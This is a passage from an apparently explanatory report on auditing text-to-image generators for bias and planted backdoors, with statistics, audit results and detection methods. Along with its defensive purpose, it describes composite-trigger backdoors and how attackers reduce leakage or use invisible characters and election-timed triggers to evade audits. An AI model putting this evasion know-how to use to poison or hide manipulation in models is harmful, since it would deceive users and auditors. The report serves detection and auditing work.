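One result suggests that some participants did notice the mix of women and men in the pictures. When participants in the third study chose which policy they would prefer an image generator to follow, 44% wanted pictures to reflect the real numbers of women and men in each occupation, 32.4% wanted equal numbers, and 18.3% said it didn't matter. Women who had seen only objects leaned towards real numbers, while women who had seen balanced or counter-stereotypical pictures leaned towards equal numbers. Most men preferred real numbers whatever they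 had seen. Women may have paid more attention to the mix, but the pictures could also have influenced them without their noticing.

The answers also show that people disagree about what counts as a skew. If a generator depicted 80% of software developers as men, a user who wanted the images to match the real workforce would be satisfied and one who wanted equal numbers of men and women would object, even if both had noticed the same proportion.

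An attack may work even if users notice nothing. Huang and colleagues warn that biased pictures could influence people subconsciously over time, and Jang and colleagues point to research in which repeated exposure makes people like something more. Sim and colleagues tested the effect of a single session, using reaction times to measure how strongly participants associated brilliance with men rather than women. Participants who had seen stereotypical pictures showed no more of this bias than those who had seen only objects. Counter-stereotypical pictures reduced the bias in the first study, gave mixed results in the second and had no effect in the third. Months of exposure could have a different effect.

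### Warnings and training

A general warning doesn't seem to be enough for people to spot manipulated images. Jang and colleagues' participants knew that some pictures had been manipulated and still flagged few of them. Huang and colleagues' participants were looking for an implanted bias, and with the subtlest method they flagged the wrong picture as often as the right one. Neither experiment included an unwarned group, so the warnings may have helped a little. But false accusations also do harm, because a service that receives many false complaints is likely to take later ones less seriously.

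Users who recognise a stereotype may still accept it. According to a machine-generated summary of *Stereotypes in artificial intelligence-generated content*, awareness alone did not stop people from choosing pictures with stereotypes that the study classed as harmless, but reducing the amount of stereotypical content did make their choices less biased. This is evidence about what people choose rather than what they notice, but it suggests that people can notice a skew without complaining about it.

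Other researchers are looking at education and better ways to present the evidence. *Understanding How Undergraduate Students Perceive Biases in AI-Generated Images* studies first-semester design students in Lisbon. It starts from the view that students often can't identify biases in the images they generate, and aims to help teachers guide them. *Can we Debias Social Stereotypes in AI-Generated Images?* (2025) includes a qualitative study of how users perceive stereotypes. Such studies can show how people reason about an image, but they aren't designed to measure how often an ordinary user would notice a problem unprompted.

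*GLEaN* (2026) tests whether a bias detection method can make a model's biases easier for the public to understand. It surveyed 291 people, recruited to represent the US population by gender, race, age and political affiliation. Here too, the participants saw evidence that someone else had gathered.

The most useful warning would probably be specific, such as "check the bags for this emblem" or "count the women among the software developers", because users are good at confirming a feature once they know to look for it. But somebody has to discover that feature first, and the few images one person sees are rarely enough to reveal it.

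## Measuring a skew across many images

Once somebody has named a feature, an auditor can check a service for it using only the service's outputs, mostly by counting. The auditor writes prompts that don't specify the feature, generates a batch of images, labels each one and calculates the bias rate. The auditor then compares that rate with a baseline, the rate they would expect if nothing were wrong.

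Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, ran a fairly typical audit of this kind. They wrote five prompts for each of 20 occupations, such as "a photo of a surgeon" and "a headshot of a surgeon". They made 20 pictures per prompt with each of four versions of Stable Diffusion, 8,000 in all. DeepFace, a program that analyses faces, labelled each person as a man or a woman. Men appeared in 76.4% of the pictures, and in 57.6% even for the ten occupations the researchers classed as historically female.

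A rate of 76.4% across 8,000 pictures is obviously not due to chance. The statistics matter more to someone who has only four or forty pictures and wants to know whether to worry.

### How many pictures a test needs

If a clean service shows an attribute with probability $p_0$ in each picture, the chance that at least $k$ of $n$ pictures show it is

$$P(X \ge k) = \sum_{i=k}^{n} \binom{n}{i}\, p_0^{\,i}\,(1-p_0)^{n-i}$$

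This is the binomial test. A very small result means chance is a poor explanation for the count. Replacing $p_0$ with $p_1$, the rate of a manipulated service, gives the probability that the test catches the manipulation.

Naseh and colleagues planted a backdoor that raised the share of dark-skinned doctors from 18.2% to 80.8%. One ordinary grid of four pictures is a decent test for this backdoor. If an auditor calls the service skewed when at least three of the four show a dark-skinned doctor, the chance of a false alarm is 4 × 0.182³ × 0.818 + 0.182⁴, or about 2%. The chance of catching the backdoor is 4 × 0.808³ × 0.192 + 0.808⁴, or about 83%.

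The same rule works badly for the backdoor that made Chinese people look old, because the clean model already did that 43.9% of the time and the backdoor only raised the rate to 68.8%. Three out of four would give a false alarm 23% of the time and miss the backdoor 37% of the time. A standard formula gives the approximate number of pictures needed:

$$n \approx \left(\frac{z_\alpha\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + z_\beta\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1-p_0}\right)^2$$

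Here $z_\alpha$ sets the false alarm rate and $z_\beta$ the chance of detection. For 5% false alarms and 80% detection they are 1.645 and 0.842, and the formula gives 24 pictures. The exact binomial calculation roughly agrees: declaring a skew when the count is 15 or more out of 24 gives 5.2% false alarms and 81% detection. An auditor who wants to catch a shift in either direction needs about 30 pictures.

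The number of pictures needed depends most on the difference between the two rates, because the calculation squares it. To detect a rise from 18.2% to 23.2%, the auditor would need almost 400 pictures. The planted skews above are much larger, so a few pictures are enough for someone who already knows where to look.

Knowing where to look, however, requires having the right attribute in mind and using prompts that contain the words that set off the skew. The calculation also assumes that the baseline is known. If the auditor has to estimate it by generating pictures from a clean model, the second example needs about 48 pictures from each model instead of 24 from one. The formula also assumes that the pictures are independent draws, which they aren't in most published audits.

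### Many pictures from few prompts

Naseh and colleagues calculated each bias rate from 6,000 pictures. Pictures from the same prompt tend to resemble each other, so these carry less information than 6,000 pictures from separate prompts would. The rate can also vary greatly with the prompt. Their Einstein backdoor produced a top hat in 74.3% of pictures for "Einstein writing a letter" but in 47.4% across the 300 prompts of the main test.

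Commercial services can be even more sensitive to wording. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (Balestrio, 2026) tested GPT Image 1.5 and Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image (the original Nano Banana) through their APIs. It used four prompts that all meant roughly "a person" and generated 400 images per prompt with each model.

| Prompt (each followed by "photorealistic") | Men, GPT Image 1.5 | Men, Nano Banana |
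|---|---|---|
| "a human being" | 99.2% | 13.5% |
| "an individual" | 92.0% | 10.2% |
| "a person" | 63.7% | 1.0% |
| "someone" | 27.5% | 0.5% |

An auditor who tried only the prompt "a human being" would conclude that GPT Image 1.5 almost never draws women, while one who tried only "someone" would conclude that it favours them.

Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of pictures by $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of pictures per prompt. $\rho$ is 0 if pictures from the same prompt are no more alike than any others and 1 if they are all the same. The GPT column implies a $\rho$ of roughly 0.4. So those 1,600 pictures provide about as much evidence about neutral prompts in general as ten pictures from ten unrelated prompts. They are still very good evidence about the four prompts used.

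For a fixed budget, adding wordings therefore usually helps more than adding seeds. Gupta and Brown recommend at least three to five wordings per occupation, which looks like a bare minimum given the table above. They also report that newer versions of Stable Diffusion are more sensitive to wording. The standard deviation across their five wordings rose from 9.6 percentage points in the oldest version to 13.3 in the newest. But with only 20 pictures per wording, chance alone produces a standard deviation of about 10 points when the true rate is 70%, so some of the measured sensitivity is probably noise.

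### Labelling errors

The bias rate also depends on the labels. When Naseh and colleagues checked LLaVA's labels against people's, the two mostly agreed. The level of agreement doesn't show which way LLaVA's errors go, but that can be worked out from the published totals. People labelled 445 of 500 pictures as showing a dark-skinned person, LLaVA labelled 437, and they disagreed on 12, so LLaVA must have missed 10 dark-skinned people and wrongly reported two. For the hat, both totals were 367 and they disagreed on 48, so LLaVA made 24 errors in each direction.

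If a labeller finds a share $s$ of the true cases and wrongly reports the attribute in a share $f$ of the other pictures, then

$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{observed rate} - f}{s - f}$$

For skin colour, $s$ is 435/445 and $f$ is 2/55. The correction moves the clean model's rate from 18.2% to about 15.5% and the backdoored model's from 80.8% to about 82.0%, so the errors had made the skew look slightly smaller than it was. This usually happens when a labeller makes the same kinds of error on both sets of pictures. An auditor can compensate by using more pictures, and would need roughly 1.8 times as many with the hat labeller's error rates.

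The same correction fails for the clean model's hats because it gives a negative number. LLaVA reported a hat in 24 of the 133 pictures where people saw none (18%), but it reported one in only 6.9% of the clean model's pictures. The likely reason is that the 500 checked pictures came from the backdoored model, which may have produced more borderline hats. An auditor should therefore check a random sample from each set of pictures by hand rather than reuse error rates from another set.

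The labeller's question also needs checking. Naseh and colleagues asked LLaVA "Do you see a dark-skinned person?", so an image of a light-skinned doctor with a dark-skinned patient could count as a hit.

Many audits do very little to check their automated labels. In Gupta and Brown's audit, one of the two researchers compared DeepFace's labels with their own on 50 pictures and agreed on 48. With a sample this small, the true agreement could be as low as 86%. They argue that no plausible labelling error could explain a rate 26 points above an even split, which seems right. The argument is weaker for individual occupations, and they flag 16 of their 80 occupation-model combinations as too close to 50% to call.

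The worst measurement errors are those that change from one model to the next. Alvero, Varuvel Dennison and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, measured how attractive the faces from 27 generators were, using prompts that never mentioned looks. According to their automatic measures, the gap between Midjourney's faces and photographs of real people shrank from 0.88 standard deviations in version 6 to 0.36 in version 8. But according to human raters, the gap grew from 0.97 to 1.62 points on a seven-point scale. An auditor with only the automatic scores would have reported that the bias was shrinking.

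Their study also has a good way to handle a biased labeller. The automatic measures gave white faces higher scores than Black ones, but bias in the measures could have caused this gap, so the researchers ran the same measures on photographs of real people. On one measure the gap was 0.23 standard deviations for photographs and 0.61 for generated faces, and on another it was 0.38 and 0.74. A constant preference in the labeller would affect both sets equally, so it cannot explain the larger gap in the generated faces.

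### Testing many attributes at once

An auditor who doesn't know which attribute to check may test many. If they test 20 unrelated attributes and accept a 5% false alarm rate for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. The number of pictures needed grows slowly as the list of attributes gets longer. To detect the rise from 43.9% to 68.8%, an auditor needs 24 pictures for one attribute, about 52 for a list of 20 and about 87 for a list of 1,000, and can use the same pictures for every attribute on the list. Getting the right attribute onto the list is harder than collecting enough pictures.

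Gupta and Brown used a less strict method, Benjamini–Hochberg, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the results an auditor reports. Nine of their ten tests remained significant after this correction. Alvero and colleagues compared scores for white and Black faces on 27 generators, using two measures for each. White faces scored higher in all 54 comparisons, and 46 of those differences remained significant after Bonferroni correction.

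No correction helps if the auditor picks the attribute after looking at the pictures and then tests it on the same pictures. In Naseh and colleagues' clean model, yellow walls appeared in 13.5% of pictures with both trigger words, so the chance of seeing them in at least three of four pictures is below 1%. But a viewer could have noticed a red chair or a cracked window instead. With a hundred such details, each as common as the yellow wall, the chance that at least one appears in three or more of the four pictures is about 59%. The auditor therefore has to write down the attribute and test it on newly generated pictures.

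### What to compare the pictures with

Gupta and Brown generated 100 pictures of nurses with Stable Diffusion 1.5, and 65 showed women. That is more than an even split would give, but less than the share of US registered nurses who are women, which is 87%. Both differences are far larger than chance would produce, so two auditors using different baselines could correctly report opposite biases in the same model.

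Somebody has to decide which population to use for population statistics, even though they look like the more objective choice. US labour statistics have no single entry for "cleaner". About 29% of janitors and 89% of housekeeping cleaners are women, so Gupta and Brown used a weighted average of 46%. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (2026) uses US census figures and acknowledges that its score depends on assumptions about the desired distribution. It isn't clear why US figures should be the target for a service with users all over the world.

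An auditor can also compare the service with a competitor. In Balestrio's test, 70.6% of the people GPT Image 1.5 drew were men, compared with 6.3% for Nano Banana. Each company could cite the other's result as evidence that its own model was fine, and an auditor could cite either result as evidence that the other model was skewed.

An earlier version of the same model is a closer match, and is the natural baseline for a platform operator who wants to know whether an update changed anything. But ordinary updates change a lot. In Gupta and Brown's pictures, the share of men went from 77.0% to 77.3%, then 81.0%, then 70.1% over four versions of Stable Diffusion. With 2,000 pictures per version, the last two changes were highly significant, but there's no reason to think that anyone tampered with the model, so a significant result shows only that the distribution moved.

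The best baseline for finding a backdoor is a clean copy of the same model. Naseh and colleagues used one, which they had because they planted the backdoors themselves. Customers of a closed service have no such copy. An operator that downloaded an open-weight model can sometimes get a clean copy from the original developer, if it trusts that developer.

The right baseline depends on whether the purpose is to assess fairness or detect change. Equal shares and population statistics are standards of fairness, which a service can fail to meet without any manipulation. Comparing a service with a reference model or an earlier version can reveal change, but a service can pass that test and still be as unfair as it was before. For example, the clean model's tendency to make Chinese people look old is normal for that model but may still be a stereotype worth fixing. *Operationalizing Fairness in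 Text-to-Image Models* (2026), a survey of audits, keeps the two purposes separate by defining bias as a measured difference, without setting a threshold for what is acceptable.

Luna, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Context Matters*, propose that auditors record these choices on a standard form called a THUMB card, short for "Text-to-image Harms-informed Use-case-aligned Metrics of gender Bias". Each card states where an organisation will use the pictures, how a gender skew might show up there, whom it could harm and which measurements the auditor should make. The cards come with a catalogue of published methods. Some of these compare pictures with real-world proportions, and others use equal shares or a chosen target.

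The amount of testing depends on the use, following the risk levels in the EU's AI Act. For classroom illustrations, the example card recommends a light audit that starts with a count of women and men. For police sketches of suspects, it calls for several kinds of measurement, full records of the settings, and repeat tests with other seeds and wordings. The researchers say nobody has yet tried the whole procedure in practice. A card like this would probably help most if the auditor filled it in before generating any pictures, because that would make it harder to switch to a more convenient baseline later.

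### What audits have found in current tools

The best-known early audits, *Stable Bias* and a study led by Federico Bianchi, date from 2023 and covered models such as Stable Diffusion and DALL-E 2. They found that the models favoured white people and men and reproduced occupational stereotypes. More recent audits show that some of these biases persist, but whether the images skew male or female now depends a lot on the product and the prompt.

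Midjourney's pictures still skew towards men. *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026) reports a test of 67 occupations in which the prompts didn't specify gender and 73.9% of the 134 pictures showed a man. The share was 82.1% when the prompt named the occupation and 65.7% when it described the role. Because the test used only one picture per prompt, it can show a skew across occupations in general but not for any particular one.

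*Generative AI May Reinforce Social Biases in Software Engineering Education* (2026) tested GPT Image 2 and Imagen 4 on pictures of software engineers, and both produced a more balanced mix in pictures of teams than in pictures of one person. GPT Image 2 showed no significant preference for men in the team pictures, while Imagen 4 still showed a small one. Both also tended to give teams a variety of skin tones. An audit that used only group scenes could therefore miss a strong skew in pictures of one person.

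*Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models* (Hammad and Sowah, 2025) found that OpenAI's older DALL-E 3 favoured women. Hammad and Sowah suggest that this may be because OpenAI made hidden changes to their prompts. The pictures alone can't show whether that is the reason.

Race has varied less than gender. DeepFace classified more than 95% of the people in Balestrio's pictures as white for both models. It classified none of Nano Banana's 1,600 people as Black or Asian, compared with 44 of GPT Image 1.5's. These are one program's estimates for invented faces, but it would be very surprising if its errors were large enough to hide a balanced mix. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* reports that Imagen 4 Fast produced a smaller share of Black people than the census figure for every prompt where that figure was above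 5%.

Alvero and colleagues found a skew in attractiveness, which few users would think to check. People rated the faces from each of the 23 generators with enough rated pictures as more attractive than photographs of real people, by 0.34 to 2.06 points out of seven. Faces from prompts for Black, Ethiopian and Nigerian people also scored lower than those for any other group on all three automatic measures, although the highest-scoring group differed between measures.

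*BAFIS* (Klassert, Ulges and Fu, 2026) collected people's opinions on pictures from five models, including Midjourney and DALL-E 3, and found that human judgements of bias correlated only partially with the usual metrics.

All of these audits measured the tools' default outputs on ordinary prompts. None tested for a backdoor, and ordinary training data could explain most of what they found. The results are most useful as baselines for later tests, but only until the provider replaces the model.

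### Scores that don't need a chosen attribute

A different approach is to describe everything in the pictures and look for anything unusual. In *Quantifying Bias in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Vice, Akhtar and colleagues (2023) use a program to caption each picture, pick out the words for objects and actions, and compute three scores.

The first, distribution bias, measures how evenly the words in the captions are spread, so a lower score means more bias, despite the name. The score is the area under the curve of word counts, sorted and rescaled so that the largest is 1 and the smallest is 0. If five words appear 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2 times, the area is 2.0. If the first word appears 90 times instead, the area falls to 0.64.

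The second score, Jaccard hallucination, compares the things in the prompt with the things in the caption:

$$H_J = \text{average of } \left(1 - \frac{\text{number of things in both}}{\text{number of things in either}}\right)$$

If a prompt asks for a doctor and a book, a picture with a doctor, a book and a window scores 1 − 2/3, or about 0.33. The extra window raises the score, and leaving out the book would too. The third measure, the miss rate, is the share of pictures that an image classifier fails to recognise as what the prompt asked for.

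In *Exploring Bias in over 100 Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Vice, Akhtar and colleagues, 2025), the same team applied these scores to 103 open models released between August 2022 and December 2024. Each model drew 100 objects three times. The researchers combined the results into a single number:

$$B_{\log} = -\left[\ln B_D + \ln(1-H_J) + \ln(1-M_G)\right]$$

where $B_D$ is distribution bias, $M_G$ is the miss rate and a higher total means more bias. General-purpose and photorealistic models both averaged about −1.60, while art models averaged −1.16 and anime models −1.15. General-purpose models improved over time, and art and anime models got worse. Stable Diffusion, for example, went from −1.64 in version 1.4 to −1.77 in the large version of 3.5.

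Much of the bias in the art and anime models is what their makers wanted. A model that draws the same cartoon character whatever the prompt will get a very poor score, though its users may be very happy with it. The 2025 version of the method also ignores common colour words, because they produced too many spurious differences. This makes sense for comparing models in general, but it would discard "yellow", the most informative word in a caption about a yellow wall.

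The 2023 study tested the scores on models with known backdoors. The researchers took four models and made two manipulated versions of each, so that requests for a burger, a coffee or a drink produced McDonald's, Starbucks or Coca-Cola products. In the milder version the brands depended on the trigger, and in the extreme version they could appear without it. The researchers then ran one set of prompts that all contained one of the three words, and another set of 369 general prompts in which only 2.4% contained one. These are the results for Stable Diffusion 1.5:

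| Prompts | Version | Distribution bias (lower = more biased) | Hallucination | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With trigger words | Clean | 12.1 | 0.73 | 1.1% |
| With trigger words | Trigger-dependent | 4.3 | 0.85 | 8.1% |
| With trigger words | Extreme | 3.7 | 0.91 | 24.2% |
| General | Clean | 7.1 | 0.66 | 1.6% |
| General | Trigger-dependent | 7.8 | 0.71 | 5.1% |
| General | Extreme | 7.1 | 0.79 | 29.2% |

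When every prompt contained the trigger words, all three scores got steadily worse as the backdoor got stronger. The same happened with the other three models, but the size of the change varied. For DeepFloyd-IF, another open model, the trigger-dependent backdoor raised the hallucination score only from 0.716 to 0.728 and the miss rate from 0.1% to 0.5%, so an auditor without the clean version for comparison would have noticed nothing odd.

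On general prompts, distribution bias was no use for detecting manipulation. The clean models already drew so many men that this skew dominated the word counts, and the most heavily manipulated version of DeepFloyd-IF got the best distribution score of all twelve models. Hallucination and the miss rate still rose, but the miss rate rose by less than one percentage point for the trigger-dependent versions of Stable Diffusion 2.0 and DeepFloyd-IF. Only about nine of the 369 prompts mentioned a burger, a coffee or a drink.

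## Finding a manipulation that only certain prompts set off

General prompts mostly missed the brand backdoor, even though any one of its everyday trigger words was enough to set it off. A composite trigger needs two words in the same prompt, so an audit could cover every common occupation without activating it.

### How often the two words meet

Naseh and colleagues searched the captions of *LAION-400M* (2021), an open dataset of 400 million captioned pictures, for their trigger pairs. They found 791 captions with both "doctor" and "reading", or about one in 500,000. An auditor who drew 10,000 prompts at that frequency would have about a 2% chance of including the pair, and would need roughly 1.5 million prompts for a 95% chance. The counts for the other pairs ranged from seven for "professor" and "cinematic" to 1,873 for "Chinese" and "eating".

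However, the researchers counted captions to see whether an attacker could find enough ready-made pictures for the attack, not to estimate what people type. *A Prompt Log Analysis of Text-to-Image Generation Systems* (Xie, Pan and colleagues, 2023) compared real prompts with the captions in open training data and found a "considerable gap". In its Midjourney log from the summer of 2022, "cinematic" appeared in 19,782 of 145,074 prompts, or nearly 14%. The count of seven captions in 400 million almost certainly understates how often Midjourney users asked for a cinematic professor.

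Still, the pairs seem to be rare in real prompts too. Naseh and colleagues searched two large collections of real prompts for 300 test prompts per pair, but found so few that they had GPT-4 write them all. One of the collections, DiffusionDB, has about 1.8 million different prompts by Xie and colleagues' count, which suggests a rough upper limit of one prompt in 6,000 for each pair. At that rate, a sample of 10,000 prompts would have an 81% chance of including the pair, so the 2% figure could be much too low.

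Even an audit that includes the pair can easily miss the effect. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 prompts contained both "doctor" and "reading". The backdoor raises the share of dark-skinned people by about 63 percentage points on those prompts, but by only 0.6 points across the whole audit. The auditor would have to break the results down by word pair to see the effect. Adding more prompts of the usual kind doesn't help, because templates such as "a photo of a surgeon" name a job but no activity.

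### Testing every pair

An alternative is to test word pairs systematically. Combining 1,000 nouns with 1,000 modifiers (verbs and adjectives) gives a million pairs, or 4 million images at four per pair. At OpenAI's listed prices for GPT Image 2, these would cost $24,000 at low quality and $844,000 at high quality.

The auditor then has to deal with false leads. If every pair had the same baseline as the clean model's pictures of doctors reading, the earlier three-out-of-four rule would again give 2% false alarms, or about 20,000 false leads from a million clean pairs for one attribute. Einstein's top hat is rarer in clean pictures, so the rule would give only about 1,250 false leads for it, but it would also catch the hat backdoor just 27% of the time.

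Retesting gets rid of most chance results. If the auditor makes 24 new pictures for each of the 20,000 leads and keeps only leads with at least 14 hits, less than one false lead should remain, and the doctor backdoor would almost certainly pass. This adds about half a million images to the original 4 million. But if the auditor checks 20 attributes with similar baselines, the retests take about 10 million images, more than the original set.

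Retesting doesn't remove leads that come from real associations in the training data. For example, the clean model's tendency to make Chinese people look old will show up in every new batch. A million pairs will include many such associations. To tell them apart from a planted one, the auditor needs a clean copy of the model or some other baseline.

Naseh and colleagues say it is "not feasible" to enumerate all the combinations. This seems right for an ordinary user or a small research group, but too strong for a large company with a list of a million pairs. Still, the number of images needed grows quickly. Lists of 10,000 nouns and 10,000 modifiers would require 400 million images, and adding a third trigger word from a list of 1,000 would require 1,000 times as many images as testing pairs alone.

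An auditor could generate fewer images by packing several words into each prompt. A prompt with five nouns and five modifiers covers 25 pairs, so 160,000 images would cover the million pairs. But a backdoor might work less well in such a crowded scene, and one attribute would be harder to label in a picture of five people.

### Looking for one word at a time

A better shortcut is to look for leakage, the extra bias that a composite backdoor causes when only one of its trigger words is in the prompt. The table shows the leakage Naseh and colleagues measured. The last column gives the sample size from the standard formula, with a 5% false alarm rate and an 80% chance of detection.

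| Word in the prompt | Planted attribute | Clean model | Backdoored model | Pictures needed, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "professor" | Female professor | 14.7% | 59.7% | 5 |
| "reading" | Dark-skinned doctor | 9.8% | 31.1% | 17 |
| "doctor" | Dark-skinned doctor | 16.6% | 33.9% | 35 |
| "president" | Bald president with a red tie | 8.5% | 18.6% | 60 |
| "Chinese" | Old person | 32.1% | 42.6% | 130 |
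| "Einstein" | Top hat | 7.8% | 13.4% | 170 |
| "president" | Yellow wall | 19.4% | 20.4% | 9,800 |

Testing 2,000 single words with 35 images each takes 70,000 images. At a 5% false alarm rate, the test would flag about 100 clean words by chance, split roughly evenly between nouns and modifiers. The auditor could then test every flagged noun with every flagged modifier, which takes about 10,000 more images at four per pair. The total is about 80,000, or one-fiftieth of the images needed to test every pair. If the auditor instead corrects for 2,000 tests at the start, testing "doctor" takes about 120 images instead of 35, and testing the whole list takes about 240,000.

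As before, the auditor needs to know the clean model's rates and use many different prompts. Someone without a clean copy of the model has no particular reason to suspect manipulation when a third of the doctors it generates have dark skin.

Attackers can also reduce leakage. Naseh and colleagues included clean pictures with only one trigger word in the attack's training set, so that the model would learn to add the planted attribute only when both words appear. Adding more of these pictures significantly reduced bias on one-word prompts. The yellow wall backdoor leaked so little through "president" that testing one word at a time would hardly help to find it, although the wall still appeared in half the pictures when the prompt had both words. One-word tests are therefore an easy way to find a backdoor that leaks, but a clean result is only weak evidence that a model has no backdoor, because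 the attacker may have trained it to leak less.

### Can a hidden trigger reach many people?

An attacker who wants to influence many people needs a common trigger, which also gives many people a chance to notice the manipulation. A rare trigger is better hidden but changes few pictures. If it appears in one prompt in 500,000, a service that handles 10 million prompts a day would get only about 20 triggered requests daily. This suggests that the manipulations an audit is most likely to miss are also the least harmful, and that auditors should start with the word pairs people use most.

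The argument works better for the user base as a whole than for individuals. According to Xie and colleagues, the median user in DiffusionDB had written 62 prompts. If a trigger appeared in 1% of all prompts, it would affect about 22,000 of the 2.2 million in that log, but someone with 62 prompts would have a 46% chance of encountering it at least once and a 13% chance of encountering it more than once. So a trigger can affect many pictures without giving most people enough evidence to suspect anything, although the operator, who has all 22,000 cases, would be much better able to notice it.

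Targeting a group makes the trade-off easier for the attacker, because different people use different words. *Exploring Language Patterns of Prompts in Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) compares users by how often they repeat themselves. "Hair" appeared in 91% of submissions from consistent repeaters but 50% of those from non-repeaters. The paper also lists common phrases, including a string of quality tags beginning with "score9" that appeared in about 41% of the prompts. An auditor who writes plain English sentences wouldn't type that string, so it could be a well-hidden trigger that reaches much of one community.

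Suppose a group writes 0.1% of a service's prompts and uses the trigger in a tenth of them. The trigger then appears in one prompt in 10,000 overall, but a member who writes 62 prompts will use it about six times. Members would therefore have more evidence of the manipulation than most outside auditors. An auditor who knew about the group could find the trigger by testing prompts that use the group's vocabulary.

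Brief events such as elections are a harder test of the argument. A trigger that combines a candidate's name with "voting" might be rare for months and then common for two weeks. Tests based on earlier prompts would miss it, and the election could be over before anyone confirmed a skew. But the attacker has to plant the trigger in advance, and the candidates are usually known by then. An auditor could test 50 names with 1,000 modifiers using 200,000 images, or $1,200 at the low-quality price. Sudden events leave auditors less time, but an attacker would struggle to plant triggers for them without using general words such as "president".

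The trade-off also assumes that harm comes from many small exposures and that people meet the trigger by chance, but a single violent or defamatory picture can do harm, and an attacker can deliver a rare trigger directly. One backdoor that Vice and colleagues tested responds to a zero-width space, which is an invisible character. Hardly anyone would type it, but an attacker could put it in a prompt shared online for others to copy. Starting with common pairs is still sensible for a general audit, as long as the auditor adds separate lists for vulnerable groups, upcoming events and unusual characters.

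### Letting a language model find the prompts

Instead of working through a list, an auditor can have software learn from each attempt which prompts to try next. Plitsis, Bouritsas and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search*, do this with a method called Bias-Guided Prompt Search. A language model writes a prompt one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, with instructions not to reveal an attribute such as gender. At each step, the software compares several continuations and keeps those with the highest score:

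$$J(a,s) = \log P(s) + \lambda \log\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} P(a \mid s, \text{noise}_i)\right)$$

Here $s$ is the prompt so far and $P(s)$ is its probability according to the language model, which is higher for natural text. The second part estimates how likely the picture is to show attribute $a$, averaged over $K$ random starts, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Small classifiers make this estimate from the image model's activations, the internal signals it produces while making a picture.

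The researchers produced 100 prompts with each method, removed any that gave away the person's gender, and made ten pictures from each of the rest. They used Stable Diffusion 1.5 and two versions that other teams had modified to reduce bias. These are the results with the stronger setting of $\lambda$:

| Model | Men, unguided prompts | Men, search for male-skewed prompts | Women, unguided prompts | Women, search for female-skewed prompts |
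|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 69% | 91% | 27% | 66% |
| Debiased by further training | 59% | 76% | 36% | 42% |
| Debiased during generation | 44% | 67% | 56% | 71% |

Small additions to the prompt caused some of the effects. Adding "with intense focus" to a prompt for a scientist raised the share of men from 65% to 95%. According to the lay summary of *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search*, Stable Diffusion 1.5 associates "thoughtful" with men and "friendly" with women. These skews look just like those a composite backdoor would produce, but they presumably come from ordinary training data.

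The search was less successful for race. It raised the share of Black people in Stable Diffusion 1.5's pictures from 6% to 27%. But when the researchers searched for prompts that favoured white people in the version with further training, the share of white people was lower (40%) than with unguided prompts (48%). Some of the prompts also weren't neutral. In the gender tests with the stronger setting, the researchers had to remove 10% to 22% of them, and one of their published examples still describes a doctor committed to "her" patient's well-being.

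An older search method, which optimises the text mathematically without a language model, did much worse. It produced strings such as "nurse kerala matplotlib tbody", and at least 93% of its prompts in the gender tests revealed the gender. An ordinary user would never type most of these prompts, so they are weak evidence of what users will see.

Plitsis and colleagues looked for ordinary biases and didn't test their method on backdoors. To find a planted attribute, an auditor would need a classifier for it, and so would already have to suspect it. The method also depends on leakage, because it builds prompts gradually. With the doctor backdoor, adding "doctor" would raise the score a little, and then adding "reading" would raise it a lot. If neither word had any effect alone, nothing would favor keeping the first word, and the search would find the pair only by luck. An attacker who trains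 away the leakage weakens both this method and one-word tests.

The search also needs access to the activations. A company running an open-weight model has this, but customers of a closed service don't.

### Disturbing the encoded prompt

The reliability tests in Vice and colleagues' 2024 paper can be run without suspecting a particular attribute. In these tests, a model counts as unreliable if a small change to the encoded prompt causes a large change in the picture. The researchers multiply the numbers in the encoded prompt by random factors close to 1, and gradually widen the range of the factors until the similarity between the new picture and the original falls below 0.9. If a prompt is very sensitive, they repeat the test on each of its tokens.

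The table gives the most common size of disturbance needed to change the picture, so a lower number means a more sensitive model.

| Model | Trigger | Whole prompt | Single tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, clean | None | 0.123 | 0.483 |
| Brand backdoor | "burger", "coffee" or "drink" | 0.077 | 0.363 |
| Rare-character backdoor | "ô" | 0.127 | 0.276 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, clean | None | 0.121 | 0.335 |
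| Object-swapping backdoor | Zero-width space | 0.116 | 0.272 |

The single-token test separated all three backdoored models from their clean versions, but the whole-prompt test missed the "ô" backdoor. The results also depend somewhat on which program is used to compare the pictures. With one alternative program, the "ô" model was slightly less sensitive than the clean model in the single-token test but more sensitive in the whole-prompt test.

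Two further tests look for the trigger among the sensitive tokens. The diversity test uses each token as a complete prompt and measures how much the resulting pictures differ. If a backdoor makes "drink" always produce a Coca-Cola, that token should score low. The other test, called generative fairness, removes a token from the prompt and measures how much the picture changes when the model follows the prompt only loosely. Removing a trigger should have an unusually large effect.

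Both tests produce a shortlist of candidates. In the brand model, "elephant" had the lowest diversity, followed by "drink" and "burger", while "coffee" was not among the six lowest. The removal test ranked "ô" fourth by influence. Neither test put the zero-width space in its top six. Clean models also produce very uniform pictures for some tokens, such as "toilet", so an investigator would still have to check each candidate.

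The test made detection easier because the researchers put a trigger in 10% of the prompts. If only one prompt in 500,000 had a trigger, a test set of ordinary size would probably contain none. The triggers were also all single words or characters with an obvious effect. The pair "doctor" and "reading" might not stand out, since each word alone still produces varied pictures and removing "reading" would naturally change the scene.

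Vice and colleagues call the access they need "grey-box", meaning it includes the encoded prompt but not the image model's weights. In practice, the auditor also has to alter the encoding and feed it back into the generator, which a service that accepts only text doesn't allow.

### Searching with pictures alone

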